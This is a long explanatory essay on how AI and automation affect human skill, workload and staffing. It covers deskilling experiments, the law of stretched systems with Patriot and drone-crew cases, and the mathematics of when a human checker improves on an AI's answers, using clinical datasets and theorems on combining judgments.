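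Experiments that control how the AI behaves avoid this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary version raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not detectably lower exam scores. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that steered learners towards one way of using the same AI. In four of them, steering learners to do more of the thinking raised their later scores.

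Most of this evidence comes from students and from sessions lasting an hour or so. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a longer experiment with professionals, run by David Autor and six Google researchers. The experiment followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, though only 91 completed it. After 90 days, lawyers with an AI drafting tool wrote patents that were 0.38 standard deviations better than those written without it. All the lawyers then reviewed a patent without AI. According to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), senior lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this review than those who had not. Juniors, those with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, and their scores spread out in both directions.

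The senior lawyers seem to have learned from the tool instead of losing skill to it. The juniors had improved most while using it, which makes their failure to improve without it easy to miss. Autor told *Fortune* that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). But only 24 juniors took the final test, seven of them in the comparison group, which is too few to show what happens to juniors in general. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

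### Whether a lost skill still matters

For some skills, losing the ability to work without AI may not matter as long as the AI remains available. Few accountants, for example, need to do long division by hand. But the loss can matter when the tool changes. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes a company whose accountants had come to rely on a highly automated software package. When the company replaced it with a less automated one, the accountants could no longer carry out one of their accounting processes, which disrupted their work.

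The answer also fails where people need the skill to check the AI. It matters little if a programmer forgets the exact spelling of a command, because the AI will supply it, but a programmer who can't debug has lost the ability to tell when the AI is wrong, and constant access to the AI doesn't fix that. The colonoscopy results are harder to judge because Budzyń and colleagues measured only work done without AI. Patients at a clinic that always uses AI need to know whether its doctors have become worse at spotting the adenomas that the AI misses.

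### Fewer experts, and too few

Deskilling also affects the labour market. Accounting clerks' pay rose because the remaining work was harder and fewer people could do it. Skilled people can also become scarce because nobody trains their replacements, even if employers need fewer of them.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, of whom 40 retire each year and 40 newcomers take their place. AI reduces the number that employers need by 20 a year. It also does the simple work that trainees used to learn on, so employers take on fewer trainees and only 10 new experts qualify each year. After ten years employers need 800 experts but have only 700, so pay would probably rise even though demand has fallen by a fifth.

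Each employer has a reason to let this happen. Training is expensive, a trained worker can leave for a competitor, and an AI may do a trainee's work for less. Fan cites several recent economic models of this process. There are early signs of the first step. Brynjolfsson (2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. This doesn't show that AI caused the fall, or that a shortage of experts will follow.

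A shortage of skilled operators would be hard to detect early. Fan points out that AI usage records show what people produce with AI, while only small experiments measure what they can do without it. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill across the population.

AI can also increase the number of people who can do a job. Crowston and Bolici describe a study of 5,179 customer service agents in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices by 34 per cent and did little for experienced staff. Where a novice with AI can do an expert's work, losing experts does little harm. Higher pay should also attract new trainees eventually, although in a field like patent law they may need seven years or more to become senior. By then AI may have improved so much that nobody needs an expert to check it, as happened in chess. An employer that stops training people now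 is relying on AI to improve that much, and if it does not, replacing the lost experts will take years.

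## Why gains in capability are spent on more and harder work

Even if operators keep their skills, a better machine may not make their work easier, because the organisation can use the improvement to get more done. David Woods calls this the law of stretched systems. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) wrote that every system "is stretched to operate at its capacity", so people soon use any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity".

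Suppose a new monitor lets a nurse watch six patients with the effort that four used to take. For a few weeks the nurse has time to spare. But the hospital has a waiting list, so the ward starts giving each nurse six patients, and managers plan around that number. The nurse is then as busy as before, and if the monitor fails, must watch six patients unaided instead of four.

Woods draws on Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner's study of the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the equipment in that war was designed to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used almost every advance to ask their personnel to "do more, do it faster and do it in more complex ways". Woods adds that operators work around the difficulties that new equipment creates, which hides those difficulties from its designers. When a workaround fails, the designers tend to blame human error.

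### The substitution myth

Planners who believe the substitution myth, that a machine can replace a person and change nothing else, overlook these effects and the new work the machine creates. Someone has to set it up, as the anaesthetists' staff did before every heart operation, coordinate it with other people and machines, and interpret what it produces. When it fails, someone has to recover the situation, as the engineer left with five unconnected wires had to.

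*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues against the substitution myth and six others: that autonomy is a single quality, that it comes in neat levels, that engineers can add it to a system like a spare part, that some machines are autonomous in every situation, that full autonomy would end the need for people and machines to work together, and that full autonomy is always desirable.

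Autonomy can mean two things. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do the job without help, and self-directed if people allow it to act without outside control. The two often don't match. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA dared to let them, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Other machines have more freedom than their abilities justify. Both mismatches create extra work for people, who have to direct the capable machine or catch the less capable one's mistakes.

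Bradshaw and colleagues accept that some factory jobs do not need people. They also expected machines to remain narrow for the foreseeable future, but AI in 2026 is much less narrow than machines were in 2013. A general-purpose AI may also be able to do some of the setting up, coordinating and interpreting. These hidden tasks are a reason to count all the work before predicting a saving, but they do not prove that people will always have to do it.

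### How the hours can grow

Better automation can increase the human workload. In a hypothetical example, a company's system handles 1,000 cases a day and refers some of them to staff. The company then installs a better system and takes on more cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that need a person | 10% | 2% |
| Cases that need a person | 100 | 100 |
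| Minutes of human time for each of these | 10 | 25 |
| Total minutes of human time | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The staff still see 100 cases a day, but the easy ones no longer reach them, so the work takes two and a half times as many hours. Total human hours equal the number of cases, multiplied by the share referred to people, multiplied by the time each referred case takes. Hours rise when the growth in volume multiplied by the growth in time per referred case exceeds the factor by which the referred share falls. Here volume grew by a factor of 5 and time per referred case by 2.5, for a combined factor of 12.5, while the referred share fell by a factor of only 5.

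This result depends on the growth in volume. Suppose that the 20 hardest of the original 100 cases took 500 minutes in total, at 25 minutes each, and the other 80 also took 500. If the new system handles those 80 and the company takes on no extra cases, its staff need half as many hours as before. Losing the easy cases makes the average case harder, but cannot by itself increase the total hours staff work. In this example, that total rises only if volume more than doubles.

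Hours can also rise even if volume stays the same, because automation can add work to each case, for instance if a reviewer must first reconstruct what the system did. The table leaves out monitoring. A 12-second glance at each of the 4,900 cases the better system handles alone would add 980 minutes a day.

How much volume grows depends partly on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. A payroll office with a fixed number of employees to pay would probably just need less staff time.

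### The Patriot shootdowns

Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) argue in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* that it is a mistake to expect military automation to reduce the need for staff, because operators have to monitor the technology and coordinate with it. They say it is also a mistake to expect operators to need less training, because they have to be highly proficient, or to expect fewer errors, because even well-meant systems cause new kinds of problem.

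The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, provides evidence mainly about training and error. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the risk of mistaking one object for another is much greater.

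The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each interception. As Woods would expect, the Army had used automation to take on a faster and harder mission. It then cut the crews' training and lowered their level of experience. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) reports that one officer later admitted the Army had thought automation did not require well-trained crews.

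American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Three aircrew died in the two shootdowns. In the first, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired at it in self-defence.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Later, electromagnetic interference made Patriot show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor launched, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile.

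The new check added a coordination task, because the officer now had to remember which mode the units were in before giving an ordinary order. Crews were also poorly prepared to doubt the system. Tests since the 1980s had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the Army had not taught crews this. It drilled them in fixed routines and often gave key positions to its newest soldiers.

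Patriot is weak evidence that automation increases errors. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable error rate, and crews could not have intercepted the nine missiles by hand. Hawley accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation. The evidence on training is stronger, partly because Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns, that it was heading for trouble. By his account, an investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army has since taught crews to question the system, but as of 2017 it had not made their training much longer.

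### Crews for unmanned aircraft

Unmanned aircraft are the best-documented case on staffing. The US Air Force had about 400 drone pilots in 2008 and about 1,350 in 2013, according to *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020) puts the number at 1,768 in December 2019. Round-the-clock patrols rose from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015.

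The Air Force calculated that it needed ten pilots to keep one patrol going for 24 hours, but it had between 7 and 8.5 per patrol, and at times only six, because it stretched its crews to fly more patrols. It tried to refuse some requests from commanders in the field, but the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, overruled some of the refusals. Training suffered, and in the 2013 fiscal year one unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions and only about 940 hours of training.

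Even ten pilots were probably too few, because the staffing study behind that figure left out several tasks, including launching and landing the aircraft, safety evaluations and some administration. Pilots are also only a small part of the staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, published before the Air Force retired the Predator drone in 2018, gives a total of about 170 people for one patrol by a Predator or its successor, the Reaper. A patrol by the larger Global Hawk took about 260 people, about 160 of whom analysed images.

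The Air Force needed more drone pilots mainly because commanders wanted more patrols. In 2016 a general told the Senate that there was "an insatiable demand" for them. The evidence above doesn't show that a drone needs more people than a crewed aircraft doing the same work. Navy Matters (2018), a blog, quotes another Air Force general as saying that a drone takes about ten people to operate, compared with 1.5 for a crewed aircraft. That figure may be the ten pilots needed for a 24-hour patrol, whereas a fighter usually lands after a few hours. These drones were also flown remotely, so the pilot's job had moved to the ground rather than to a machine.

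The figures on training are mixed. The Air Force spent about $65,000 on the first stage of a drone pilot's training, compared with $557,000 for a pilot of crewed aircraft. But the later course at its main drone training unit grew from 49 training days in 2009 to 83 by 2020.

Automation can save labour on one task without reducing the total needed. Daniel Vardiman, a US Navy fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, compares destroyers from the Second World War with today's. Their five-inch guns once took 15 to 27 sailors to operate and now take six. But the whole crew, 329 on one wartime class, is still between 300 and 400, because the Navy has given destroyers new missions such as missile defence. Modern destroyers are also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation.

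### Whether the law can be tested

People who study accidents and overworked crews naturally come across stretched systems. They have much less reason to write about a crew whose new equipment made its work easier. So even from a long list of cases like these, we can't tell how often organisations use an improvement to take on more or harder work.

The law as Woods worded it in 2002 is also hard to refute. It gives no measure of a system's capacity and no time limit, so its defenders could explain away any relief by saying that the organisation hasn't used it up yet. Woods added the condition that the organisation is under pressure to perform well and be efficient, but this helps only if researchers measure the pressure separately from the result.

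In a 2025 interview summarised by the podcast Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, Woods gives a more modest version of the claim that is easier to test, saying that leaders rarely use a new capability to lower the workload or create a safety buffer. To check this, researchers could choose a large group of workplaces before a new tool arrives, record how much pressure each is under, and follow the volume of work, its difficulty and the staff's spare time for several years. If workloads fell and stayed down in many of the workplaces under pressure, this claim would be wrong.

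An employer can also use an improvement to cut jobs and keep the remaining people as busy as before, so a fall in staff numbers would not contradict the law. The law therefore doesn't imply that better automation raises the demand for operators, which also depends on how much more work there is to do.

Organisations can also protect spare time. In January 2017 the Air Force approved a policy that gives drone units periods away from combat for training and leave, and it planned to apply it fully by 2024. The policy required more crews, but in September 2019 a fifth of the authorised drone pilot positions were still empty.

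### AI at work in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of AI in ordinary workplaces disagree about whether it makes work more intense. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees for eight months in 2025. Ye observed people at work and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done. They sent prompts to the AI during lunch or in the evening, and kept several tasks going at once. Willison (2026), a blog post that quotes the researchers' article, gives the example of workers who wrote code by hand while AI generated another version.

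The workers often took on this extra work without being asked. They described it as exciting at the time, but some felt busier and more stretched in hindsight. Ye warns that the extra effort can then become the expected standard. Woods describes a similar pattern, but here the workers added much of the extra work themselves. The study is still in progress and covers one company, with no comparison group.

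A much larger survey, Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), suggests the opposite. It covered 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI at work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly used the saved time for leisure during working hours. But they relied on workers' own estimates of time and output, and 36 per cent of users said their output had fallen, often because they were not yet used to the tools.

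Other results also show no simple rise in workload. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved office workers time without detectably changing their mix of tasks. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) reports a study of 22 software developers. AI lowered their perceived workload in one part of the study, but in another they rated the tasks they did with AI as more mentally demanding, perhaps because they used it for their harder tasks.

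The disagreement may arise because workers differ in how much control they have over the time they save. An office worker who finishes a report early can often keep the spare half hour, especially if no manager notices. The drone pilots could not, because commanders were waiting to assign any spare crew to another patrol. Suh and Oh expect that employers will have to change workers' incentives before the saved time becomes extra output. If employers do so, the Korean workers' leisure may be temporary too.

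## When a person and an AI together beat either alone

Organisations that use AI to get through more cases often keep a person to check its answers. The check takes time, and it improves accuracy only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. To define synergy formally, let X be the truth in a given case, H the person's unaided answer, A the AI's answer and F the final decision. The pair has synergy if the final decision is more likely to be right than either answer alone, meaning that Pr(F = X) is higher than both Pr(H = X) and Pr(A = X). If Pr(F = X) is higher than Pr(H = X) but not Pr(A = X), the pair has only augmentation.

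### The ceiling on choosing between two answers

A person who checks an AI usually chooses between two answers, the AI's and their own. When both are wrong, either choice is wrong, so the pair's accuracy can't exceed 1 − Pr(both wrong).

Suppose again that a doctor gets 80 diagnoses out of 100 right and an AI gets 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 2 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.1), and the ceiling is 98 per cent. If the doctor misses every case that the AI misses, both are wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the ceiling is 90 per cent. The AI reaches that by itself, so synergy is impossible.

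To reach the ceiling, the doctor would have to pick the right side in every disagreement. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, makes this perfect chooser the standard that a team has to beat. A team that only chooses between the two answers can at best equal that standard, so by this definition it never achieves complementarity. The standard is useful for measuring how much accuracy a team loses through wrong choices. But an employer deciding whether to keep a checker needs the ordinary test, which is whether the pair beats the AI alone.

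The ceiling doesn't apply when the final answer can differ from both the person's and the AI's. If a person estimates a quantity at 90, an AI estimates it at 110 and the truth is 100, the average is right although both estimates were wrong. A programmer who edits an AI's code may also produce something better than either would have written alone. Most formal results on synergy concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a torn ligament, so they are a poor guide to this kind of joint work.

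### Rescues and harmful overrides

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe each case with three digits, for whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The person and the AI disagree in four of the eight possible patterns.

| Pattern | Person | AI | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
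| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The person overrode the AI's mistake (a rescue) |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person overrode a correct answer (a harmful override) |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted the AI's correction |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a correct answer |

Human correction means that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right, or Pr(101) > Pr(010). Algorithmic correction means that when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right, or Pr(011) > Pr(100).

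Campagner and colleagues prove that if agreed answers always stand, these two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for synergy. The pair's accuracy is the total probability of the patterns that end in 1, and the AI's accuracy is the total probability of those with 1 in the middle. Patterns 011 and 111 belong to both totals, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Patterns 001 and 110 never occur, because they require the person to drop an answer that the AI shares. The pair's gain over the AI is therefore Pr(101) − Pr(010), and by the same reasoning its gain over the person is Pr(011) − Pr(100). Synergy requires both gains to be positive.

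If people sometimes drop an answer that they and the AI agree on, each of these differences must exceed Pr(110) − Pr(001), the net harm from doing so. If the AI is more accurate than the person overall, only the human correction condition needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "broken leg" for cases in which a person rightly overrules a formula. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can correct it. Human correction helps only if people identify real exceptions more often than they see exceptions that aren't there.

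A person can settle most disagreements correctly, both when only the AI is right and when only the person is, and still make the pair less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and a person gets 800, with unrelated mistakes. In 190 cases only the AI is right, and in 40 only the person is. The person settles 60 per cent of each group correctly, which many researchers would count as appropriate reliance on the AI. The person then corrects 24 of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overrides it in 76 cases, so accuracy falls from the AI's 95 per cent to 89.8 per cent. The pair shows augmentation, because it beats the person's 80 per cent, but not synergy, because it doesn't beat the AI.

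### What a stronger AI demands of its checker

The human-correction condition gives a standard for the checker. Let a be the AI's accuracy on the cases that the person checks. Suppose the person corrects a share c of the AI's errors and changes a share f of its correct answers to wrong ones. The gain over the AI alone, as a share of the checked cases, is then c(1 − a) − fa. Like the theorem, this derivation assumes that an answer stands when the person and the AI agree on it. The gain is positive only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a).

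| AI accuracy | c/f must exceed | If c is 30%, f must stay below | Most that can be gained if c is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% | 6 points |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% | 1.5 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% | 0.3 points |

A better AI therefore needs a checker who is better at telling its correct answers from its errors. Suppose a person catches 30 per cent of an AI's errors and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of its correct answers. Over 1,000 cases with an 80 per cent accurate AI, this person corrects 60 errors and overturns 8 correct answers, raising accuracy to 85.2 per cent. With a 99 per cent accurate AI, the same person corrects 3 errors and overturns about 10 correct answers, lowering accuracy to 98.3 per cent. Accuracy falls because the AI now makes so few errors that most of the person's objections are mistaken.

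Each check is also worth less as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a check costs $10, and a person catches 30 per cent of the AI's errors and never spoils a correct answer. Checking 1,000 cases costs $10,000. If the AI is 80 per cent accurate, the person prevents 60 mistakes, at about $167 each. If it is 99 per cent accurate, the person prevents three, at about $3,333 each. An employer would still pay for this if a mistake could kill someone or cost millions. Growth in volume can also keep checkers employed, since 20 times as many cases would contain as many errors as before. But it doesn't make each check more valuable, so the employer would still have to think that preventing a mistake is worth $3,333.

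Holding c, the share of the AI's errors that a person catches, at 30 per cent is a simplification. The share will fall if the AI's remaining errors are subtle, and may rise if they are strange errors that any trained person would notice.

The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, though missing a cancer is usually far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If each rescue does ten times as much good as each harmful override does harm, the required ratio at 99 per cent accuracy drops from 99 to 9.9. A person can also check only the cases the AI marks as doubtful. If an AI that is 99 per cent accurate overall is right in only 70 per cent of those cases, the person needs a ratio of about 2.3.

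### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in data from seven medical studies. In each study, they compared clinicians' diagnoses without the AI, the AI's answers and the clinicians' final diagnoses.

| What clinicians judged | AI | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final | Rescues | Harmful overrides | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | No |
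| Heart traces (ECGs) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | No |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | No |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | Yes |

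In the knee study, radiologists corrected 202 of the AI's 306 errors, about 66 per cent, but also overrode 238 of its 1,242 correct answers, or 19 per cent. The ratio of these shares is about 3.4. To beat an AI that is right in 80 per cent of cases, the ratio has to be above about 4. The result was slight augmentation but no synergy.

In the colorectal study, the 954 rescues far outnumbered the 251 harmful overrides. The doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone, so improving on the doctors was the harder test. The AI did improve their accuracy, because they accepted 827 of its corrections and gave up only 540 correct answers of their own.

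The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from intervening, so its errors go uncorrected.

The counts do not support that explanation, although the pattern is clear in the table. In the four failures taken together, clinicians overrode the AI too much. When they had been wrong and the AI right, they kept their wrong answer in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66 per cent). When they had been right and the AI wrong, they gave up their answer in only 169 of 1,188 cases (14 per cent). Clinicians in the ulcerative colitis study also kept 66 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI was right, but they still achieved synergy because they were right more often than the AI when the two disagreed.

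A simpler explanation is that people tend to stick to their own answers whether or not the AI is more accurate than they are. This does harm mainly when the AI is more accurate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people do this because they want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, underestimate how accurate the AI is, and trust human judgment more than a machine's.

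Seven studies are too few to establish a general law, and five of them used a simulated AI. Researchers who choose a simulated AI's answers also choose how accurate it is and whether its mistakes are easy to notice. The dataset's counts are also questionable. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans should produce 1,440 decisions, but the counts for the knee study add up to 1,548. The ECG counts add up to 840 instead of 420, and the X-ray counts to 288 instead of 84. The spinal study used only 12 images, so its nine-point gain could depend heavily on which images the researchers picked.

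### How the colorectal doctors chose

In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists 504 video clips of colorectal lesions and asked whether each was an adenoma. This study has the most consistent numbers, with 10,580 decisions counted out of an expected 10,584. The doctors judged every clip without the AI's diagnosis, and then again with it at least two weeks later, so some of their changes of mind may have had nothing to do with the AI.

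Whether there was synergy depends on how one scores the AI. Its diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next, and in about 1,500 cases the doctors judged it uncertain or did not notice it. The 73 per cent figure counts these cases as errors, and they make up about half of the AI's errors, so in many of the 954 rescues the doctor may have had no clear AI answer to override. Without these cases, the AI was right 84.9 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' final 80.2 per cent. That comparison is unfair to the doctors, because their figure includes the clips on which the AI gave no clear answer. When Reverberi and colleagues had a computer program interpret the AI's output and counted uncertain results as errors, the AI scored 79.3 per cent, so by that measure there was slight synergy.

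The study is more useful for showing how the doctors decided when to trust the AI. They rated their own confidence and how confident the AI seemed, and both ratings were good guides to accuracy. The AI was right 91 per cent of the time when it seemed very confident and 67 per cent when it seemed very unsure. When a doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, the doctor switched in 89 per cent of cases if the AI seemed very confident, but in only 28 per cent if it seemed very unsure. Nobody had explained to the doctors how the AI worked. They seem to have judged its confidence by whether its diagnosis stayed the same as the video played.

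Psychologists call the ability to tell one's good judgments from one's bad ones metacognitive sensitivity, and Campagner and colleagues consider it the main skill behind human correction. It is a different skill from diagnosis. The expert endoscopists in Reverberi's study were more accurate than the novices but worse at separating good AI advice from bad. The AI raised the novices' odds of a correct diagnosis by 61 per cent and the experts' by 15 per cent. The experts' difficulty in judging the advice may partly reflect sensible caution, because they were more willing to accept a false warning of an adenoma, which is safer than missing one. Even so, an employer can't assume that the most accurate doctors will also be the best at checking AI advice.

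### Why confidence is not enough

The endoscopists' method suggests a simple rule for any pair: go with whoever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no such rule is safe in every situation, even if each party's confidence perfectly matches its accuracy.

Peng and colleagues assume that the person and the AI each give a calibrated probability. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 90 per cent chance of having a disease, 90 per cent have it. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party in any situation, which is a much lower standard than synergy. They prove that the only reliable rules essentially always follow the same party. Any rule that really combines the two probabilities will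 do worse than both parties in some situations.

An invented clinic with 120 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Patients who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 100 patients a 90 per cent chance of being ill, and 90 of them are. The doctor gives the other 20 patients a 20 per cent chance, and four of them are ill. The same is true of the AI. Each classifies 106 of the 120 patients correctly, or 88 per cent. But they disagree on 20 patients, and each time the more confident of the two gives a 90 per cent chance and is wrong. Following the more confident one therefore gets only 96 patients right, or 80 per cent. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55 per cent in each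 disagreement, which also leads to the wrong answer.

The clinic could do much better if it knew that patients are always healthy when the doctor and the AI disagree about them. It would then get 116 patients right, or 97 per cent, the most this pair can achieve. The clinic can't learn this from either party's calibration, which measures how well one party's probabilities match outcomes across all patients, not just those on whom the other party disagrees. It could learn it only from records of both parties' answers and the actual outcome for each patient.

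Peng and colleagues identify this kind of record as one way around their theorem. Another is independence, since combining opinions works well when people's mistakes are unrelated, but nobody can guarantee that a person's mistakes will be unrelated to an AI's. The theorem also has an exception for certainty. When a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, it is always right, so the other can safely defer to it. This supports a modest division of labour in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. But people who feel certain are often wrong, so the exception applies less often in practice than in theory.

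The theorem covers fixed rules that use only the two probabilities, but a doctor can also look at the patient. It means that a rule that worked in one hospital may fail in another, so each hospital needs its own evidence. The theorem doesn't imply that synergy is rare or rule it out at a particular hospital. Experiments are needed to measure how often pairs achieve it in practice.

### Shared mistakes

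The ceiling on choosing depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong about the same cases. The correlation between their errors measures this. It is zero when their mistakes are unrelated and positive when they tend to coincide. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation, then

Pr(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and an AI is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, their joint accuracy can reach at most 98 per cent. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers that ceiling to 92 per cent. At 0.67, the doctor misses everything that the AI misses, so the pair can do no better than the AI alone. If the AI is 99 per cent accurate, this happens at a correlation of only 0.2. The same correlation may therefore leave plenty of room for synergy with a weak AI but none with a strong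 one.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for the highest correlation at which synergy is possible. Under this formula, two equally accurate parties need a correlation below their accuracy, so below 0.8 if each is right 80 per cent of the time. But the formula is exact only when both are barely better than guessing, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so it is unsuitable for judging strong AI systems.

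In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and several image-recognition programs identify objects in distorted pictures. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Adding a program's answer to a person's could help more than adding a second person's, even if the program was less accurate than the person. But a mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. The programs are now very old, and later AI systems that learn from human writing may share more of people's mistakes.

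Byun and Wilder (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They studied people who do not know how accurate an AI is on the task at hand, as often happens with a new model or a new use. If the AI's forecasts are at all informative and its errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some way of using those forecasts is guaranteed to improve on the person's own. If the correlation is positive, this guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person. The guarantee covers only augmentation, since Byun and Wilder compare the pair with the person alone.

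The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22 in forecasts of the results of 43 social-science experiments. It was 0.96 on another set of forecasting questions, but the human forecasts there had an average squared error of 0.514, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question. The 0.96 correlation is therefore probably weak evidence about competent forecasters.

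Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors more different from people's by changing its instructions. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation (−0.34) between the two sets of errors. In that attempt, they told the AI to reason as a contrarian about the social-science experiments. The squared error of the AI's own forecasts rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but that of the combined forecasts fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049. An organisation that chooses an AI only by how accurate it is alone could therefore pick one that helps its staff less.

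Errors often coincide because the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who overlooks this overlap. A doctor might see a worrying blood test, hear that the AI also suspects the disease and become more confident, without realising that the AI's suspicion came from the same test. In this model, such double counting means that correct and informative advice can make decisions worse.

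Whether a person and an AI do better together depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, the pair does better than either alone until the AI becomes strong enough to do best by itself. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one makes the pair better than either alone, and a still better one should work alone. If the overlap is large, the pair is never best, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over.

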